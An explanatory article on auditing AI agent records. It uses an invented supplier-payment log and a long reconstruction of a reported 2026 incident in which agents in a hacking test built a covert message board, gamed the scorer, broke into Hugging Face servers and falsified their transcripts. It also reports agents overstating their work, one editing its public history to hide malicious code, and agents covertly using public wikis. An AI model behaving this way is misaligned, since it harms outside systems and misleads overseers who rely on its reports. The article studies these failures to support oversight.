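# Auditing AI logs and chains of model calls when the records are hard to read

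## What AI systems log and what an auditor needs from the record

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. It may read files, search the web, run commands, send email or move money, and the result of each step affects what it does next. People rarely watch all of this as it happens, so anyone who later wants to know what an agent did has to work from the run's records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing the agent's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against a policy and assigning responsibility.

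Two organisations hold most of the records. The operator runs the AI system and keeps its logs. The provider supplies the model, often through a paid interface, and may hold text that the operator never receives.

### What a run leaves behind

A run starts with a prompt, which contains the user's request and any standing instructions from the operator. Many models then write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model acts by issuing a tool call, which is a request to run a command, search, or use another program. The agent software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. The transcript is the ordered record of one run, from the prompt to that message.

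Transcripts grow quickly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The median session contained 59 tool calls.

Other machines keep records of the same run for different purposes. A network gateway logs the connections that leave the organisation. An authorization server logs each permission it grants. If the agent visits a website or pays a supplier, the website or bank logs what it receives. Some operators also link all the operations that served one request into a trace, which is made up of timed units called spans.

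The log below is invented. A small joinery firm has an agent that pays its suppliers, and an employee named Okafor has asked it to deal with the week's invoices.

| Line | Time | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Agent software | Task from account *okafor*: "Pay the invoices due this week." |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | Agent software | Tool call: open invoice_2207.pdf. Result: Brandt Timber, €4,800, pay to account ending 3310 |
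| 3 | 09:14:31 | Model | Reasoning: "Supplier's email gives new bank details. Invoice is due. Pay it." |
| 4 | 09:14:40 | Agent software | "Approve" button pressed in chat window, account *okafor* |
| 5 | 09:14:44 | Payment gateway | Transfer of €4,800 to account ending 7741, credential *finance-agent* |
| 6 | 09:14:52 | Model | Final message: "I checked the invoice against the purchase order and paid Brandt Timber €4,800." |

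### Who wrote each line

The model wrote the reasoning in line 3 and the final message in line 6. The agent software wrote lines 1, 2 and 4. Line 5 comes from the payment gateway, a part of the firm's own infrastructure that every transfer must pass through and that the agent does not control. The receiving bank has its own entry for the transfer, which is not in the table and which the firm would have to ask for.

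The sorting matters because an agent's final message is its own account of its work, and such accounts leave out a lot. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the closing report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Length explains much of that figure, since the median report made only four claims and a summary is meant to be shorter than the log. The false claims are more serious. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and had not run any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contains no push command. It is uncertain how common such claims are, because the language model used to judge them agreed poorly with a human reader and was too lenient toward the agents.

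In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower question that can be answered from a transcript, whether an agent read every file it was asked to review. They gave sets of files to agents built on twelve models, then used the tool calls to check whether any text unique to each file had reached the model. A single line was enough for a file to count as read. Even by this lenient test, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything, and a reader with only the final message could not have told the two groups apart.

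Users report that agents also misstate their actions outside experiments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent failures that users described, put 679 cases (10.3%) in this category. People who post complaints are not a random sample, so the percentage does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The agent software's record is better evidence because the software, not the model, records each tool call as it happens, but it is still not independent of the agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents in the attack ran one command while the transcript showed another, and about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained small falsifications of this sort.

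Records from the operator's infrastructure and third parties are harder for an agent to influence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and on 28 July 2026 its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff then found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When project members challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make that activity look harmless. The traffic alert did not depend on anything the agent had written. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the incident, advises organisations to ask whether agents need write access to systems that may later serve as evidence.

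### Three questions for the payment log

*Who authorised the payment?* Line 1 contains a general instruction, and line 4 shows that somebody using Okafor's account pressed a button. Neither line names an amount or a payee. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a similar constructed case, in which an agent emails a document to an outside address after a confirmation in its chat window. The firm's policy requires a grant (a permission from the authorization server) that names the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. The server's log holds no such grant, so the email broke the policy if that log is complete for the period. For another email in the case, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. The paper's verdict there is "undecidable", because a grant may have been issued and its record lost.

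An auditor at the joinery firm would therefore set line 4 aside at first, ask for the authorization server's log, and look for a grant covering €4,800 to the account ending 7741. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft internet standard under which confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Even a matching grant would not show what Okafor understood when approving it.

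*What had the agent read?* It opened the invoice. Its reasoning in line 3 also mentions an email with new bank details, but the log contains no tool call that opens an email. The agent may have read the email in an earlier session, a subagent may have read it and passed the details on, or the model may have made it up. Smyth and colleagues had to gather subagents' records separately before they could measure what had been read, because agent products store them differently. The purchase order in line 6 raises the same difficulty. The auditor can conclude that the check did not take place only if the log lists every file the agent opened.

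*What did the agent do?* The evidence is strongest on this question. The gateway recorded €4,800 going to the account ending 7741, while the invoice listed the account ending 3310. The final message names Brandt Timber as the payee, which is true only if Brandt Timber owns the account ending 7741. The receiving bank can confirm who owns it, but the firm's own log can't.

Lowenstein Sandler recommends running a "reconstruction test" before anything goes wrong. For one consequential workflow, staff try to establish from records alone the agent's instructions, its credentials, the outside parties it contacted and the actions that needed approval. They also check which of the records would still be available 90 days later.

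### Four properties of a usable record

**Completeness** is the share of relevant activity that the record contains. The payment log is probably incomplete, because of the email, although nobody has altered its six lines and anyone can read them. Zhao and colleagues prove that a log alone can't establish that nothing is missing from it. They compare two imagined histories. In one, an agent takes two actions, both with permission. In the other, it also takes a third action without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both, so no rule based only on the log can tell the histories apart, even if the log has a valid signature. One proven violation is therefore enough to refute the claim "a person approved every payment", but confirming the claim requires evidence that no payment is missing from the log.

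The problem also appears in tests on real agent software. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a separate program that logs every request the agent software sends to the model and every reply, then compares this ledger with the software's own record. In a trial with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, Zhao and colleagues found that the outside ledger flagged all 28, while a tamper-evident chain over the software's own log flagged none.

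A log entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. In another example, the log shows a query to customer records and then an outgoing email. It omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked and the human approval of the second version, so an auditor cannot tell whether the email that went out was legitimate or a second attempt to get around the policy. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log is an attractive target for thieves because it may hold the full task, personal data and details of access credentials.

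**Integrity** means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since they were written. Suppose an employee opens the firm's database the next day and changes 7741 to 3310 in line 5. Every event still has an entry, the text is clear and the names are in place, but the evidence of the misdirected payment is gone. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such changes on a scale that rises from no protection to logs that only accept additions, then hash chains, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one so that later changes show, and finally digital signatures. None of these makes an entry true. A signed log would preserve the model's sentence about the purchase order exactly as the model wrote it, but would add no evidence for it.

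**Legibility** is how well a reader, human or machine, can recover what a record means. If line 3 were a block of encrypted text, the log could still contain every event, in its original form and under the right names, but an auditor would lose the only hint of why the bank details changed. Nian and colleagues treat legibility as largely a matter of whether enough fields survive for each action, rather than as a separate property. That works for a database call with a missing query, but less well for complete reasoning text that nobody can follow.

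**Attribution** links a recorded action to the agent, the person and the authority behind it. Line 5 names the credential *finance-agent*. If three agents share that credential, even a complete, intact and readable log may not show which of them sent the money. Longer chains of delegation make attribution harder. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not which agent assigned the task. In the AISI incident, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

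There is no settled method for attribution yet. In a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ask the public how to bind an agent's actions to human authorisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trails coherent when several organisations' agents work together.

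### What makes records hard to read

Logs can be hard to read partly because agents write in machine shorthand, shortening words to codes that other agents on the same task can understand. METR reproduced a message containing the string "TASK_IMPOSSIBLE_NOSB_BUT_RESEARCHING", which is one of the easier examples. Tool calls may also contain files or commands encoded as long runs of letters and digits, which an auditor must recognise as encoded and decode before reading.

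Providers also make records harder to read when they encrypt a model's reasoning or replace it with a summary. According to Lowenstein Sandler's comparison of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the full reasoning for its own incidents, while AISI had only summaries from the providers and warned that these may be less faithful than the original text.

Long records are hard to read even when every sentence is plain. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Finally, models can pass each other arrays of numbers from their internal computations instead of text. A person can't read such an exchange, even if the log stores every number correctly.

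## The Hugging Face investigation: rebuilding events from agents' records

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the records of more than a thousand of its agents. About 700 of these agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody at OpenAI had planned. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which also studies risks from advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI was both provider and operator, so the researchers depended on it for almost everything they read.

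### What happened in July 2026

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sealed-off environment (a container) with no direct internet access, and intended each one to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to get the flag.

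The agents shared one service, an internal store from which they could install software packages. On 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders and writing the messages in the folder names. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July, according to METR. Within hours of the board's first message, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would search their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI did not actually run.

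On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more dropped other work to join in. In its own technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

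OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents for another week. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. These matching entries linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, but the investigators needed the agents' transcripts and messages to learn why the agents had attacked and how they had worked together.

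### The two sets of records

The first set was a copy OpenAI made of the message board on 20 July. The part of the package store that served as the main board held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", a prefix the agents gave their messages. METR believes they did so because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put "zz" at the top. With an OpenAI researcher's help, the investigators also examined the other 18.8 million entries. Most seemed to come from attempts to cheat on hacking tasks and did not look like messages.

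The second set consisted of about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Most came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The two sets of records overlap because each message an agent posted appeared both as a tool call in its transcript and as an entry on the board. An investigator could therefore look for the agent that wrote a message, or check which messages an agent had read before it changed what it was doing.

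OpenAI chose the transcripts, and it changed its method for the third visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web addresses. A set chosen this way can show how the break-in worked but not how common the behaviour was, and it may omit activity that nobody thought to search for. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's folder name followed by "zz". This returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. The advantage of this search is that an outsider can say what it leaves out, namely agents whose surviving transcripts never mention the board.

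### Sorting the messages and rebuilding the files

The first message on the main board read:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The transcript of the agent that wrote this message explains what it means. The agent had named itself PHASEONE after the program it had to attack, and ARV010841 was the flaw it had to use. "No consumer" means that no other part of the program uses the flawed code's output, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. The agent was asking for ideas because its task was impossible. Other agents often appeared to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they shared context with the author, since they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

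Nobody could read 1.2 million entries this way, so the investigators sorted them by pattern. Most messages start with a word that shows their type, and a regular expression (a rule for matching text) can pick out that word. The table shows the results for the whole board.

| Category | Typical opening | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| File fragments | zzFILE | 1,048,169 |
| Information and ideas | zzINFO, zzANSWER | 37,597 |
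| Questions and requests | zzASK, zzHELP | 19,327 |
| Results | zzRESULT, zzDONE | 6,753 |
| Coordination | zzHOLD, zzVETO | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | various | 3,146 |
| Uncategorised | none | 81,751 |

The rules placed about 93% of entries in a category, and the investigators suspect that most of the remainder are file fragments too. The smaller counts are less certain. AI agents wrote most of the rules, and METR is not fully confident that they work as designed. METR writes that about 63,000 messages are not files, but the categories in its table add up to 70,677 (own arithmetic). A separate rule for finding messages addressed to a particular agent probably misses many. Another rule was meant to find automatic reports about the scorer, but most of its 351 matches are probably false positives.

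File fragments make up 87% of the entries because the board limited the length of each entry. An agent that wanted to share a program or a bundle of notes converted it into a long string of letters and digits, cut the string into numbered pieces and posted each piece separately. To reverse this, the investigators used deliberately broad rules to gather entries that had the same opening and a sequence number, then put the pieces in order, joined them and tried to decode the result.

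The investigators counted a reassembled file as complete if it opened as a valid file of a known type. This test is demanding for compressed archives, which made up most of the files, because they normally contain a checksum and usually fail to open if pieces are missing or misplaced. 4,489 files passed. Another 1,366 groups of fragments showed clear signs of being files, such as a recognisable file header, but were incomplete or corrupted. Together, these 5,855 files averaged about 180 fragments each. The investigators ran or inspected only a small share of them, so they know much more about how many files the agents exchanged than about what the files contained.

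An opening such as "zzASK" marks a message as a question but doesn't give its subject. To sort messages by subject, the investigators had a model pick out from the transcripts the most important messages that each agent had written or acted on, and note the context. They then matched writers with readers. The resulting database held about 110,000 messages, more than the agents had posted, partly because it included failed attempts to post. It was still good enough to show large shifts in what the agents were doing. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

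The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, when the larger set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to its author, they learned that "PHASEONE" was part of an agent's name.

### Testing for missing transcripts

A log cannot establish on its own that nothing is missing from it, as Zhao and colleagues proved. The investigators had a second record to compare with the transcripts, and they used it as follows:

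1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted to the board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments.
2. For each message, an AI agent searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the tool call that had posted it. If the search failed, the agent tried again by other methods.
3. If the tool call turned up, the dataset contained both the author and the action.
4. If only the author turned up, the dataset contained that agent but had lost part of its activity.
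5. If neither turned up, the author's transcript was probably missing.

The search traced 93 messages to the exact action and six more only to the agent. It found no author for the remaining message. These figures come from METR's text, but the rows of its table add up to 101, so there is a counting error of one somewhere.

The partial matches show how activity went missing. In three cases the transcript stopped between half an hour and three and a half hours before the message was sent. Two other messages came from one agent whose container had reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but messages already on the board stayed there. This agent later wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

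METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 does not quite support the first figure. The 95% interval for 99 successes in 100 runs from about 94.6% to 99.8% (own arithmetic, using Wilson's method), so the true share could be slightly below 95%. For the second figure, the same calculation for 93 in 100 gives 86.3% to 96.6%. A separate estimate, based on how often containers reset and for how long, suggests that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with the tracing result.

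The test gave a much worse result for the earlier set of about 285 transcripts. The investigators drew 100 messages on their second visit and judged that 15 concerned Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. After accounting for missed matches, it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

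The difference between three and six matches shows how much the result depends on the search. A poor search makes a dataset look less complete than it is, and a false match makes it look more complete. But both searches showed that most of the activity was missing. The investigators wrote in their 7 August draft that they might have missed important events. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to examine a larger dataset. The comparison showed both sides how much was missing, which a general complaint about access would not have done.

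The completeness figures apply only to the main board. Agents also passed messages through other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the store. METR found this estimate consistent with what it saw but did not check it carefully. The sample also gives more weight to agents that posted often, and it cannot include agents that read the board without posting.

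### Estimating when each action took place

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators could put one agent's actions in order but could not easily compare their timing with that of another agent's actions.

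The investigators solved the problem by looking for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or receiving a dated reply from a web server. They then estimated the times between these moments by counting the steps in the transcript. If an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 220, the method would place step 210 at 14:05. It assumes that every step takes equally long, so one very slow command can make the estimates around it inaccurate.

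To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the others and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by only about 20 minutes.

The method was probably less accurate than these results suggest, because the known times tended to cluster. Most hidden times therefore had another known time close by, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without known times or at the beginning and end of a run. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes. This check was small, but it used times from OpenAI rather than from the transcripts.

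Errors of a few minutes barely affect a graph of hourly activity, but they matter when working out which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call shortly before another agent announced to the board that it had falsified one. METR does not know why the earlier agents' methods failed to spread, and one possibility it gives is that the estimated times are wrong. In another transcript, a falsified call appeared to predate the board. The investigators think this was probably a mistake in the order of events, the time or the classification.

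### Transcripts that agents had altered

The agents tried to alter their transcripts because they expected the scorer to check them. If an agent had already seen its flag on the message board, its transcript would show that it had not obtained the flag in the intended way. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated reason for altering a transcript was to fool the scorer, not people.

The investigators measured this interest with a classifier sweep, in which a model goes through every part of a set of logs and flags one specified behaviour. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were higher, at around 50%, because they used looser criteria and included other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

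Far fewer agents succeeded. They falsified at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agent then wrote in its reasoning that the false output had worked. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the sweep missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the board.

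All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to recognise, because the output did not fit the command and the agent's preparations were visible earlier in the transcript. In their chains of thought, the agents also described what they were doing, with no apparent effort to disguise it. Access to this raw reasoning made the false entries much easier to identify. METR is not sure why the agents were so open. One possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may not have learned to guard against a scorer reading them.

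Agents also tried to change entries already in the record. They found log files inside their own containers, and many edited or deleted them. This did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a different mechanism had recorded those. Agents often recognised this, and one described the local log as "Not source of truth". Some deleted the files anyway in case it helped.

Keeping the record separate protected stored transcripts from the agents' attempts to edit them. The transcripts still contained false tool calls, because the result of each call came from the agent's own environment. If the agent had tampered with that environment, the system recorded a false result.

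The records were also vulnerable to container resets, which some agents tried to trigger to wipe the incriminating part of a transcript. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful reset would have erased some of the evidence that it had happened. The investigators therefore relied on the message board, which resets did not erase and where agents had reported a long series of failures.

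METR could not rule out more skilful alteration of the transcripts. Its main argument against this is that it found only crude tests, and would have expected to see some intermediate attempts if agents had learned to tamper without leaving a trace. The agents' behaviour somewhat supports this argument, because they developed their methods in stages over several days and shared them on the board. The argument would be weaker for an agent that worked alone and did not tell others what it was doing.

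The board's contents are harder to verify. Agents tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators never saw an attempt succeed. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the package store, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators had no transcripts from that later break-in. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board, because agents had little reason to. The completeness test could not have detected any messages lost before OpenAI made the copy, because it drew its sample from that copy.

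### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. They excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its internal investigation and the adequacy of its safeguards, so the investigators could not examine whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

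OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They spoke to nine researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the activity, so the investigators could not run it to test whether it would behave the same way again or under slightly different conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

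Readers of the published report saw much less than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information, and it withheld details such as how often containers reset. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published. Some of the others appear as paraphrases, with marks where the investigators were unsure of the meaning. Paraphrasing compressed text involves interpreting it, and readers cannot check the interpretation without the original. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

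The investigators also disclosed a non-financial conflict of interest. They did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

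### How OpenAI's own report compares

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the outside investigation, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 pages for OpenAI's report and 91 for the other. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' findings, but they did not see its report before publication. The two accounts agree closely on when the main events took place (all times are UTC):

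| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents begin exchanging messages | by 17:00, 8 July | 16:01, 8 July |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | about 09:40, 10 July | 09:41, 10 July |
| An agent reads files from a Hugging Face server | about 04:40, 11 July | 04:38, 11 July |
| An agent runs commands on a Hugging Face server | about 16:00, 11 July | 16:07, 11 July |

This agreement is encouraging, but the investigators took some technical details of the attack from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face, so it is not a fully independent check. The reports also differ on some points. For example, METR says the agent that searched for credentials on 10 July found two that worked, while OpenAI says it found 14.

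OpenAI's account begins much earlier, with the first file that an agent wrote to the package store, on 20 April. It dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent asked whether others had a file it needed. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other events as warnings that the company missed. The outside investigators had only one transcript from before 6 July. It showed that an earlier board had existed, but they could not have reconstructed those two months from their own data.

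The two reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI presents it mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR bases this on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI agent read them and judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these judgements closely. Most of the 100 agents expressed both motives, and the investigators note that the two were often hard to separate. The transcripts support the view that the scorer mattered a great deal to the agents, but they do not establish which motive was the main one.

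The most serious disagreement is about the altered transcripts. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI's review did not include those 96 transcripts. OpenAI does not specify which logs it means. An auditor could settle this by asking for the graders' and monitors' copies of the 96 runs and comparing them with the transcripts, starting with the one that shows "SPOOFTEST".

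## Tracing agents from the records of the websites they used

OpenAI gave the researchers who reconstructed the July 2026 attack access to the agents' transcripts. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, had no such access. In late August they searched the public internet for signs of other agents. They found more than 15,000 edits that agents had made since May on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

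### What DseWiki had kept

Anyone can edit DseWiki. Its page histories store the text of past edits, and its public server logs record the network address behind each request. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) put ordinary use at 20 edits in a decade, so they had very little human activity to separate from the agents'. This would have been much harder on a busy wiki.

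A moderator deleted many of the agents' pages in June, but the researchers rebuilt most of them from the page histories. A few could not be recovered because the wiki does not keep very short edits. In total, the researchers counted about 17,000 edits on DseWiki and 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. The agents made about 13,000 of the edits in the week beginning 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a small burst of activity on 1 and 2 July.

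The researchers also used the posts to work out what the agents had been asked to do. Each agent had to look up facts on the web in several rounds, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, then as little as 65 seconds for each follow-up. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so they posted answers for one another, even though they were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it.

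### How strong the link to OpenAI was

Four clues pointed to OpenAI, and they came from records that different parties had produced.

| Clue | Who produced the record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | The agents | Anyone can type any name |
| 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service | The wiki's server | Azure has many other customers |
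| OpenAI's page-fetching tool opened the same pages within minutes of an edit | The wiki's server, matched with addresses OpenAI publishes | A customer was running agents on OpenAI's models |
| People at OpenAI addresses viewed the wiki from 21 June, and the edits stopped a day later | The wiki's server, matched with a public registry | OpenAI was looking into a customer's agents and cut them off |

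The names are the weakest clue, since a prankster could have chosen them. The Azure addresses point weakly to OpenAI, which relies on Azure more than any other leading AI company does. The fetching tool is much better evidence, because the agents could not choose which addresses it used. Von Arx and colleagues counted 380,901 requests from it in June alone. These requests show that OpenAI's models were probably involved, but not who was running them.

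The researchers argued that OpenAI itself operated the agents, partly because of their scale. The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider, and OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked some of their behaviour in a product sold to customers. The visits from OpenAI's offices are further evidence. Thirteen of the visiting addresses belong to blocks that the public registry lists under OpenAI's name. The researchers attributed another 42 to employees because the browsing looked similar, which is weaker evidence. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, so a coincidence is unlikely. Even so, the public records could not quite rule out that the operator was a large customer whose access OpenAI had ended.

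OpenAI's confirmation removed most of that doubt. Before publication, the company told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the "wiki incident" as a case of misalignment, meaning that its agents had not followed human intentions. OpenAI compared the incident to others it had disclosed and argued that the industry lacks a standard for reporting them. It did not say when it had learned of the activity, but the date can be estimated from the server logs, which show the first visits from its offices 75 days before the Reuters story (own arithmetic).

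The wiki holds only what the agents posted. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the task was part of training or a test, and they expected the agents' chains of thought to provide far better evidence of motive. They also could not establish how thousands of agents had come to use the same obscure site. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, an explanation that only OpenAI could check.

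Publishing the data helped others find more sites that agents had used. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases, and he was sharing further sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September. A search like this finds agents that resemble the ones already known, so it can't reliably show how many others there were. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that OpenAI said its own review had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale, but testing that claim would require the company's logs.

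### What agents left on scanning and archive sites

Other traces were on services that open web pages for users. One is urlquery.net, which checks links for malicious content and publishes a report on each page it opens. Another is Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. When an agent used one of these services to open a page, the service often kept a public copy of the request.

The web addresses that agents request can reveal what they were trying to do. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, examines a burst of more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The researchers decoded the numbers in the addresses. One stood for the 2017–18 school year, another for victims of race-based bullying, and four more for particular states. Together they matched a question in a public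 test of web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of such victims. The researchers could therefore identify the agents' probable task without seeing a prompt. Over 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai". The tag is a clue, but anyone could have planted it, as with the names on DseWiki.

The same burst included a crude attempt to make the site's database return more data than it should. In the 40 seconds before the attempt, an agent sent a series of odd values. Cable and colleagues could not say why because they did not have the agent's reasoning. The attempt failed, and the department reported no effect on its services.

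Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, spent 48 hours examining website records and published its findings on 1 October in *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026). Using only public data from March to September, the firm found that agents had reached test versions of websites belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and the UN's trade and development body, among others. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the firm knows. The firm also found probes for exposed configuration files on a climate data site, but no evidence that any succeeded.

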